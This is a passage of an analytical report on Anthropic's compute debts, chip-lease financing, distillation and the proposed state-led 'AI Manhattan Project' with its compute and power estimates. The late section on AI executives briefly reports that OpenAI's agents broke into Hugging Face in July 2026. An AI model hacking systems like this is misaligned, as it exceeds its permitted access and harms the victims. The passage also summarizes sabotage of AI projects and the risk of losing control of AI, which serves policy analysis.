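IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributes the first figure to Reuters, which also reported that about 80 per cent of the spending could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. The second figure comes from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware gives minimum purchase commitments of about $55 billion for the same date, and the two amounts are hard to reconcile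 even though the lower one excludes equipment leases.

Anthropic left the total blank in its October prospectus, so Tom's Hardware added up the deals named there and got an upper figure of $807 billion, as did MarketWatch. Anthropic's later total excludes the expected Google chips but is still higher, because it includes contracts that the prospectus did not describe individually. Adding the $125 billion to $150 billion expected for the Google chips brings the total to between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion.

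The $900.9 billion is the best figure for what Anthropic has signed, but the company may not have to pay all of it. More than $200 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to cancel.

### Borrowing against chips

In 2026 investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for Google TPU systems with more than a gigawatt of capacity, all for Anthropic's use. Neither Anthropic nor Google is the borrower. Epoch AI describes the arrangement, which works as follows:

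1. Anthropic commits to leasing the systems for five years.
2. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. This company exists only for the transaction.
3. It draws the loan in about 16 instalments as the racks arrive, buys them and leases them to Anthropic. It expects to have drawn about $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loan.
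5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the sale brings in too little, Broadcom makes up the shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

The instalments keep the debt in line with the equipment that secures it. One company holds the racks, the lease and the loan, so lenders can judge them without judging everything else Anthropic does. The lenders are divided into groups, called tranches, which are repaid in a fixed order.

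| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

A2 has two advantages over B, Broadcom's backstop and an earlier place in the queue for repayment, so the gap of 2.75 percentage points between them doesn't measure the value of the backstop alone. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the A lenders would get their $30 billion back from the sale, the B lenders would get $2 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing. If the racks sold for $20 billion, the B lenders would lose everything and Broadcom would owe the A lenders $10 billion.

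A senior tranche without a backstop would probably have paid between 5.75 and 8.5 per cent. The backstop is therefore worth at most the full gap of 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion.

Banks and investors announced a second deal of this kind, for $63 billion, on 26 October. After a default, Broadcom would pay the difference between the sale price of the equipment and 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). The backstop in the first deal covered 87 per cent of the debt. Lenders therefore accepted a larger share of the risk on a much larger loan, which suggests they had become more confident.

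Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards the rent on its chips. The 9 per cent interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, so $10 billion of postponed rent would grow to about $15.4 billion in five years if the interest compounded annually. If Anthropic fails to meet revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom could convert the debt into shares at 85 per cent of their market price. Including this loan and the maximum amounts of both backstops, Broadcom could have up to $114 billion at risk on one customer.

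These promises concentrate risk because, if demand for AI dropped, Anthropic would be more likely to default, the racks would sell for less, and Broadcom's own sales would fall, all at the same time. TPUs may be especially hard to lease to someone else. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA noted that fewer customers can use them than can use Nvidia's chips.

### Loans for the buildings

Separate loans finance the data centres that house the TPU systems. Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build sites with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI. Each project company owns its site, leases it to the cloud company Fluidstack, and repays its lenders from the rent. Fluidstack leases the sites to Anthropic.

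Google supports the rent much as Broadcom supports the chip lease. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, if Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, it received rights to acquire shares in the developer, TeraWulf. The $3.2 billion Lake Mariner loan still pays 7.75 per cent, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche. Google's support starts only when the lease does, so the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings first. Google's support covers the whole loan, so there is no unsupported part to compare to tell how much it lowered the rate.

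### Whether finance is the immediate limit

Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its main evidence was that lenders arranged much of the financing for Anthropic's $50 billion building programme before the company's revenue surged in 2026. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, and lenders supplied nearly the whole sum. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to extend the same financing structure to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

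Bond investors have since become more cautious. Several fund managers expect the main agencies to rate Anthropic's debt as "junk", one or two steps below investment grade, and junior debt from its financings has traded at yields above 10 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). KBRA had already rated it one step below investment grade in June.

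A higher interest rate alone would not stop Anthropic. If the rate on the whole $34.5 billion were 10 per cent instead of 5.75, the extra interest would be about $1.5 billion a year, or 2 per cent of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The amount investors can lend is a more serious constraint. Many pension funds and insurers can't buy junk bonds, and the US junk-bond market is about $1.7 trillion, compared with $8.6 trillion for investment-grade company bonds. At the price of the first deal, the chips for 20 gigawatts would cost roughly $690 billion. Lenders could supply that much only if guarantees from financially stronger companies allowed the debt to be sold in the investment-grade market.

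Those stronger companies include the hyperscalers, whose spending is overtaking their cash flow. This is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion, because a profitable company with good credit can borrow for years after its investment exceeds its cash flow. But Google then relies on the same credit to borrow for its own data centres and to support Anthropic's. Neil Sun, a bond manager at RBC, said many of his colleagues did not want to buy hyperscalers' bonds, according to Omni's *Wall Street räknar med att Anthropic får skräpstatus*.

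The strain is clearest at the smaller cloud companies. The analyst Nick Patience wrote on the day of the listing that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 15 per cent, that Nscale had not yet found the financing its Anthropic contract depends on, and that Lambda had missed a deadline for securing a site. Together, the Nscale contract and the part of the Lambda contract that Anthropic may now cancel are worth almost $80 billion.

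For capacity due in 2027, Epoch AI's view still looks right. Anthropic has the cash, and Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, named power and labour as the shortages. The case is weaker for the end of the decade, when repayment depends on revenue that doesn't yet exist. According to EconoTimes, Amodei has said Anthropic plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it thinks possible.

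### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

A company that can't get such loans can still train a model that would have been at the frontier some time ago, because better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers disagree about how fast the required compute falls.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then both at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold reduction each year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for language models halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their confidence interval was 5 to 14 months (5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year). In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

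These rates determine how much it costs to match an earlier leading model. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance to a third each year, matching the leading model from a year ago takes one fifteenth of the compute used to train today's. The table applies this calculation to a leader whose current training run costs $1 billion.

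| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Cost to match the leader of 4 months ago | 1 year ago | 2 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | $490 million | $120 million | $14 million |
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | $410 million | $71 million | $5 million |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | $370 million | $50 million | $3 million |
| 5.3-fold (Ho and colleagues, upper end) | $340 million | $38 million | $1 million |

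The length of the lag affects the cost much more than the disputed rate does. A developer that can accept a two-year lag needs a few million dollars for the training run, while one that wants to stay within four months needs more than a third of the leader's budget. Neither figure includes experiments or staff. The calculation also assumes that followers know the leaders' methods, many of which are secret.

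Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the gains from 2012 to 2023 to particular inventions. They attributed most of the gains they could explain to the switch from older networks to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so algorithms improved much more slowly for small models than for large ones.

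### The open-weight lag and distillation

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it or train it further. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A company that needs only a nearly current model can therefore download one and pay nothing for pre-training.

By the calculation above, if the leader's run cost $490 million, like Grok 4's, a follower four months behind would need $165 million to $240 million for its own. But Z.ai, whose main models are open-weight, spent only about $27 million on all its final runs in the period that Denain and Wu examined. This may be partly because four months is the lag of the best open-weight model at any time, and a typical one is further behind. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of followers, who know which tests to prepare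 for, and the comparison leaves out models that the leaders use internally before release.

Another part is distillation, which replaces much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning with worked examples from a stronger model. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek tried both methods on an open-weight base model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, after reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent after training on examples produced with R1.

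Training an existing model further can cost very little. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions with reasoning taken from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. The resulting model did better than OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. The $14 excludes what Alibaba had already paid for pre-training and what Google had paid for the model that supplied the reasoning.

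Larger efforts are affordable too. Anthropic accused MiniMax of using 13 million exchanges. If each produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, the answers cost about $390,000. MiniMax's yearly R&D compute bill was hundreds of times that.

Distillation works only after someone else has built a stronger model. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that progress beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Leading developers can also block suspicious accounts or hide their models' reasoning, which makes the examples less useful for training.

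### Leading and following

Chinese developers show how much companies behind the frontier can achieve with less compute. DeepSeek V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth of its estimated compute, equivalent to a 2.8-fold reduction each year. MiniMax and Z.ai developed competitive models on a small fraction of OpenAI's R&D compute budget. Their Hong Kong listings raised about $620 million and $560 million, respectively. Anthropic's listing raised more than a hundred times as much.

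Mistral, a French developer, is in a similar position but lacks a home market as large as China's. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion from investors led by ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. It trained Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model released that December, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Running that many chips for 100 days would cost about $18 million at $2.50 per chip per hour. Mistral could afford dozens of such runs, but the €1.7 billion would have covered less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026.

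To lead, a developer needs around $10 billion a year for R&D compute, based on the estimate for a developer that does a billion-dollar training run. It also needs clusters that few companies can finance without cash from a hyperscaler or a guarantee from a supplier. Lenders have offered such terms to developers whose revenue is already growing very fast, so it is hard for a newcomer to start out as a leader. Public money could change that for developers backed by a government.

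Followers also affect whether leaders can repay their debts. Anthropic's chip leases last five years, while an open-weight model may match its best product within months. So far, customers have paid enough for the newest models that Anthropic earns a large margin over its serving costs. If customers became satisfied with models a few months old, competition from cheap followers would reduce that margin while Anthropic still owed the same rent on its chips.

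## The case for a state-led AI project, and how large it could be

Public money could pay for clusters that private lenders would not finance, but advocates of a state-led project usually cite national security rather than cost. The best-known proposal is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects US security. The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a higher bar than matching people at most intellectual work.

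The commissioners named no budget, but they wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, so that suppliers would have to fill the project's orders first.

### The argument in four steps

Leopold Aschenbrenner had published a fuller argument five months earlier in *The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

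1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, will decide which country is strongest militarily.
2. Private companies cannot protect it from theft, and their executives should not command it.
3. China is close enough behind that a lead of a few months could matter.
4. The US government must therefore take charge of developing it.

The first premise depends on AI improving weapons quickly. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research, make a decade's progress in a year, and then design new weapons. He thought the whole US arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. If AI improved weapons more gradually, rivals would have time to copy or counter each advance, and a lead of a few months would matter much less.

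Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Unlike the atomic bomb, AI is already a commercial product with many civilian uses. Aschenbrenner argued that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which companies were free to develop once the government had built the weapon. He expected the same to happen with superintelligence.

The second premise involves two concerns, theft and command. A trained model is a file of parameters, so a spy who copies the file gets the model without paying to develop it. Aschenbrenner thought that probably no private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence, and that this alone was enough to justify a government project. Command is a concern because an executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Aschenbrenner preferred to rely on the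 courts, Congress and the military chain of command, which have kept the government's own weapons in check.

The risk of theft is a stronger argument for government protection than for government development, because intelligence agencies could help guard models that private companies continue to build. Aschenbrenner's own plan was similar. He did not think the government needed to nationalize the companies outright, and compared the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

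He expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. As a precedent, he cited Congress's response to Covid in the spring of 2020, when it appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP within weeks.

### How close China is

In 2024 the commissioners wrote that the gap between leading American and Chinese models was "quickly closing". Their evidence included a ranking of language models with four American models at the top that April. By June only two American models remained at the top, and the next five came from Chinese-backed companies, according to InformationWeek's *The New Cold War*.

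More recent findings support the claim that Chinese models are close, but suggest that Chinese developers depend on American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report in November that Chinese open-weight models perform near the frontier, but that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the US-China commission judged in its own 2026 report that China still has significantly less computing power, mainly because of US export controls. Chinese companies have partly got around the controls by using Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia.

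Chinese developers can stay close behind by learning from stronger models, but they can't get ahead that way. China could take the lead if its researchers found a cheaper method, if its government pooled the country's chips, or if its spies stole an American model before release. The third premise is therefore better evidence of the danger of theft and copying than of an even race.

A state-led project could stop others from copying its models through distillation only by limiting who can use them. Distillation requires only a model's answers, which any customer can buy, so better protection of the parameters would not prevent it. The government could impose such limits on private developers too.

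### Whether a government would do better

Adam Thierer rejects the case for a state-led project in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that companies discover which ideas work by competing in markets. If the government controlled AI, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and "soft" nationalization, such as public shareholdings. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

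His objection matters because developers spend most of their R&D compute on finding out what works. Five competing companies can try five approaches, while a merged project might commit early to one. But the companies keep their results secret and probably repeat many of one another's experiments, which a merged project could avoid. A government could also fund rival teams within one project, much as the Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing material for a bomb at once.

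Aschenbrenner expected the US government to act late and clumsily, as it did at first with the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials took months to fund the physicist Enrico Fermi's research, and then gave him only $6,000. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that such delays set the project back at least a year. Aschenbrenner still thought a government project would handle the safety problems better than start-ups under commercial pressure, though he was not confident that it would handle them competently.

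### How a rival might respond

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts that AI will be decisive for military power but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that if the United States tried to build superintelligence alone, it might succeed and be able to dictate terms to China, or it might lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten China's survival, so China would have a strong reason to disable the project before it was finished.

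They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival could respond in increasingly severe ways:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or quietly make the training less effective.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centres' cooling systems or power plants.
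4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
5. The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because sabotage would be relatively easy. A large data centre in the desert is visible to satellites, and many of the best researchers who would work there are Chinese nationals. Burying the site would not stop insiders or hackers, and it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

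Hendrycks and colleagues also feared that a race would make governments reckless. They thought officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control of the technology. By comparison, before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

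This argument also applies to private companies, whose attempts to build superintelligence could alarm China just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves described several corporate efforts already under way as "AI Manhattan Projects". But a state-led project would make the danger worse by turning the pursuit of dominance into official policy and by gathering researchers and chips that are now spread over many sites into fewer targets.

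Deterrence through sabotage may not last either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI projects will become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The tight security that Aschenbrenner wants could have this effect, because a rival would lose its milder options but still have the same reasons to act.

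In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Aschenbrenner had earlier called the government project inevitable and questioned only whether it would be any good.

### What AI executives said about nationalization in 2026

Public discussion of nationalization began around the start of March 2026, during the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", Futurism reported. He added that this didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory". He also called a close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important", according to a fuller quotation on SoylentNews.

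Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to the US military, told a technology conference that if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and abandoned the military, the result would be "the nationalization of our technology". Elon Musk called this a good point.

Karp predicted a political backlash, while Aschenbrenner had predicted a response to espionage and military need. Proposals later in the year also came mostly from concern about wealth and private power. In June Donald Trump spoke of making AI companies "a partnership in this revolution", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By July Altman had suggested that leading AI companies give the public a 5 per cent stake, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize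 the AI Companies* (2026) that a weapon of mass destruction should not be in the hands of oligarchs. Changing who owns the companies would not by itself produce a larger training run.

Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to help push Washington towards a state-led project. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House later reached an accord with AI developers on outside evaluation, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), but did not take over their work. Aschenbrenner expected the project to start in 2027 or 2028, and that date has not yet arrived.

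### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated how much computing power a US AI project could gather. They assumed that the government would start the project, combine private computing resources, and spend about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They wanted to find the physical limits, so they assumed that money and political support would be available. They did not recommend such a project or predict one.

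The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US GDP at its peak, and NASA's spending reached 0.8 per cent at the height of Apollo. The same shares of GDP in 2025 would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. The United States has been willing to spend on this scale for an urgent project, though an AI project might need more or less.

Peak-year spending is also a poor measure of an arms race's total cost. In a newspaper column whose Arabic title means "Artificial intelligence is not the new 'Manhattan Project'", the historian Adam Tooze cited a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race from 1940 to 1996. He also pointed out that the state paid for the Manhattan Project, while technology companies and Wall Street are paying for AI.

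The Trump administration's Genesis Mission, which uses AI for scientific research, is far smaller than the Manhattan Project, to which the administration has likened it. AI developers have pledged $2.4 billion of compute to the mission, according to Townhall. That is about 2 per cent of the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost in today's terms.

### From $244 billion a year to a training run

Berg and Ho assume in their first calculation that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years and then uses all the chips for one 100-day training run.

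| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware budget for one year | $244 billion × 0.8 | $195 billion |
| Peak speed bought in the first year | × 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per second per dollar | 4.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second |
| Peak speed after three years | × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3<sup>2</sup>) | 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second |
| Operations in 100 days at peak speed | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |
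| Allowing for 40 per cent utilization | × 0.4 | 5.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |
| Using 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed | × 2 | 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |

The factor of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware. The 1.3 means a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power each year. Using the Manhattan Project's share of GDP instead of Apollo's would halve the result to about 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

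The price assumption looks reasonable. It implies about $45,000 per H100 in the first year, including each chip's share of the servers and network, and about $35,000 for the same computing power in the second. The planned Colossus 2 site costs about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building.

The assumptions about speed are more optimistic. By Denain and Wu's figures, using 8-bit numbers makes the H100 only about 1.5 times as fast, which would lower the result to 9 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Reinforcement learning would lower it further. If it made up a fifth of the computation and ran at 10 per cent utilization, while the rest ran at 40 per cent, overall utilization would be 25 per cent. With both changes, the run would reach about 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, roughly half the published figure.

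### The second route

Berg and Ho's second calculation starts from the hardware that the US private sector already had or was likely to buy. They took Nvidia's data centre revenue for 2023 and 2024, multiplied it by the US share of the world's AI compute, and subtracted depreciation over four years. This put the value of existing hardware at about $99 billion. They then extended the trend in Nvidia's revenue and projected future spending of about $230 billion a year, close to Apollo's share of GDP.

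Together, the existing and future hardware came to about 27 million H100-equivalents. The first calculation implies only about 17 million. Berg and Ho wrote that 27 million H100-equivalents could do about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 100 days, but they did not show the calculation. With the same settings as in the first route, the result is lower:

27 million × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP

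Reaching 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would take about 65 per cent utilization, well above the usual range. They concluded that a national project could complete a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2027. That figure is between their two results and close to the recalculated one.

A run of that size would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and 500 times as much as Grok 3, the largest known model when Berg and Ho wrote. They estimated that the project would make such a run happen about two years earlier than it otherwise would. As a check on that estimate, if the largest run grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in July 2025, it would reach 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in late 2029, almost two years after the project's date. At fivefold growth, it would get there in spring 2029, a little over a year after the project's date.

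### Testing the power figure

Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They started from a server with eight H100s, rated at 10.2 kilowatts, assumed that chips would become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, and added 10 per cent for cooling and other overheads. They then multiplied by 0.4 because utilization was 40 per cent.

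The last step makes the figure too low, because a chip waiting for data does no useful arithmetic but still draws a lot of power. If the chips ran near full power throughout, the factor of 0.4 would not apply, and they would need about 7.4 ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 gigawatts.

| Power drawn, as a share of the rated maximum | Power for 27 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 40% (Berg and Ho) | 7.4 GW |
| 75% (average assumed by Cottier and colleagues) | 13.9 GW |
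| 100% | 18.5 GW |

Figures for real sites also suggest 7.4 gigawatts is too low. At the ratio of power to chips planned for Colossus 2, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 gigawatts, excluding cooling. However, chips installed in 2027 should be more efficient.

The correction weakens Berg and Ho's conclusion that power would not hold the project back more than chips would. They based this partly on the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that companies already planned to install in 2027, which would cover 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5 gigawatts.

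They also suggested expanding a site already under construction. Planned capacity was 3.4 gigawatts at Abilene, Texas, and 4.5 gigawatts at Homer City, Pennsylvania. Expanding Abilene to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 3 per cent of Texas's generating capacity, and expanding Homer City to the same size would take about 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's. Expanding to 18.5 gigawatts would take about 10 per cent in Texas or 29 per cent in Pennsylvania.

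Paying for the generating capacity would be easier than building it quickly. Berg and Ho put its cost at about $8 billion. At the higher figure it would be $20 billion, which is still under 3 per cent of the $732 billion the project would spend over three years. But an earlier Epoch study found that power plants above 3 gigawatts have taken about five years to build.

Berg and Ho deliberately tested the hardest case, in which all the chips are in one place. Spreading the run over several sites would make the power easier to find, but the sites would need fast connections between them, and the chips would spend more of their time exchanging data.

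### War, chip supply and experiments

The circumstances most likely to produce a national project could also cut off its chips. Berg and Ho gave the example of a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China's military has made steady progress towards being ready to invade Taiwan in 2027, according to the US-China commission's latest report, which Gertz described in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. Readiness does not mean that China will invade, but 2027 falls within the project's schedule, and a project that needed three years of chip deliveries would depend on peace until the last ones arrived.

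Berg and Ho also left out the effect of the project's own demand on prices. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, even though no government was buying on this scale. If the project pushed hardware prices up by the same amount, it could buy about a quarter less computing power with the same budget.

Experiments also limit how fast the project could move, because researchers need the results of small runs to decide what to test at the next size up. Berg and Ho cited GPT-4.5, which took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. The project they describe would go from a run the size of Grok 3's to one 500 times larger in less than three years. More chips would let researchers run more tests at once, but they would still have to wait for the results of one stage before starting the next.

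The schedule is already tight. A 100-day training run that ends on 31 December 2027 has to start by 22 September, and the chips must be installed and the training method settled before then. The government could not finish in time if it also wanted to build the site underground to protect it from attack.

### Private spending has passed Apollo's share of GDP

Berg and Ho expected private purchases of AI hardware to match Apollo's share of GDP. Private spending has since far exceeded that. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that worldwide AI capital expenditure of nearly $1 trillion a year equals about 3 per cent of US GDP.

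| Spending | Share of US GDP | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion in today's terms |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 0.8% | $244 billion in today's terms |
| AI capital expenditure worldwide, 2026 | about 3% | nearly $1 trillion |

A project on Apollo's scale would spend $732 billion over three years. The AI industry was spending that much about every nine months. The comparison is not exact, because some of the industry's spending happens outside the United States.

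There could also be enough chips by the end of 2026. The world's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents would reach 60 million if it tripled in 2026, as it did in 2025. The United States would need 45 per cent of that stock to have the 27 million that Berg and Ho projected, a year earlier than they expected. A government would therefore add little by matching private spending, and could do more by changing how the country uses the chips it already has.

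### What pooling adds

No single developer controls most of these chips. Berg and Ho estimated that putting US computing resources under one organization would give it four to five times as much compute as the largest existing project. If it devoted the same share of its compute to its biggest run as that project did, the run would also be four to five times larger. At the usual growth rate, this would bring progress forward by about a year.

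Epoch AI's later estimates support a similar figure. At the end of 2025, the five leading US developers together had roughly 6.5 million H100-equivalents, assuming Google DeepMind had about 2 million and Meta's frontier lab had half of Meta's chips. Pooling these chips would have given the project 3.8 times OpenAI's compute. Using every AI chip in operation worldwide would have given it about nine times OpenAI's compute, but many of those chips are outside the US government's reach.

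Pooling alone is far from enough to reach 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. The table breaks the increase into steps. Every row except Grok 4 uses Berg and Ho's assumptions of 100 days, 40 per cent utilization and 8-bit numbers.

| Run | Compute in FLOP | Increase over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | |
| All of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 23-fold |
| All chips of the five leading developers, end of 2025 | 4.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.8-fold |
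| 27 million H100-equivalents | 1.8 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 4.2-fold |

By far the largest step comes from using every chip for a single run. OpenAI could have done this without government help, but only by stopping all experiments and shutting down ChatGPT for more than three months. Private developers have no reason to do this. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a 100-day shutdown would interrupt about $19 billion of sales while most of its computing bills continued.

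A government could decide that a larger model was worth the disruption, but it would still need to run experiments. If the project served no customers and, like OpenAI in 2024, used about a tenth of its R&D compute for final training runs, 27 million H100-equivalents would provide about 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP for those runs over a year. That is about a third of what the 100-day calculation gives. Berg and Ho's 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP is therefore better read as a limit on what the hardware could do than as the likely size of a run.

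The benefit of pooling compute will also shrink if the leading companies keep growing faster than the rest of the industry. If OpenAI and Anthropic each held 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, the project would have only 2.5 times as much as either company even if it took every AI chip in the world.

### Priority and power

A government can also put its project first in the queue for new chips. The DX rating would do this, and the Manhattan Project had a similar priority, called AAA, for supplies. Priority doesn't increase the number of chips that factories can make in the short run, so the project's extra chips would come at the expense of other buyers. The five leading developers had about 40 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, so taking over the rest would have multiplied their total by 2.5 at most.

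Government help could make the most difference in securing power. The industry can already install chips quickly. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally have been impressive for a project of that size. Power plants take years to build, and both Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief compute officer have named power as a main constraint. Berg and Ho suggested that the government could use the Defense Production Act to move the project's orders for generating equipment ahead of others and to take electricity from existing plants nearby. Taking electricity from existing plants would be much faster than building new ones, but other users would go without it until new plants replaced the supply.

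## How government money and powers would change who pays

A training run uses chips, electricity, buildings and staff time, and the cost of these resources is about the same whoever pays. Public support usually moves that cost, or the risk that the money will be wasted, from companies to taxpayers. It lowers the total cost only in special cases, such as when faster permits let a developer switch on chips that would otherwise sit idle.

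Stargate, the largest American plan announced so far, did not include public money. Donald Trump presented it at the White House in January 2025 as a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres over four years. The first funders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations (Arab48, 2026). At $125 billion a year, Stargate would match the Manhattan Project's peak spending in today's terms. Its investors and lenders would bear the loss if it failed.

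The table shows how each public instrument would change that arrangement.

| Instrument | Who puts up the money | Who loses if the model fails | Who gains if it succeeds | Resource cost |
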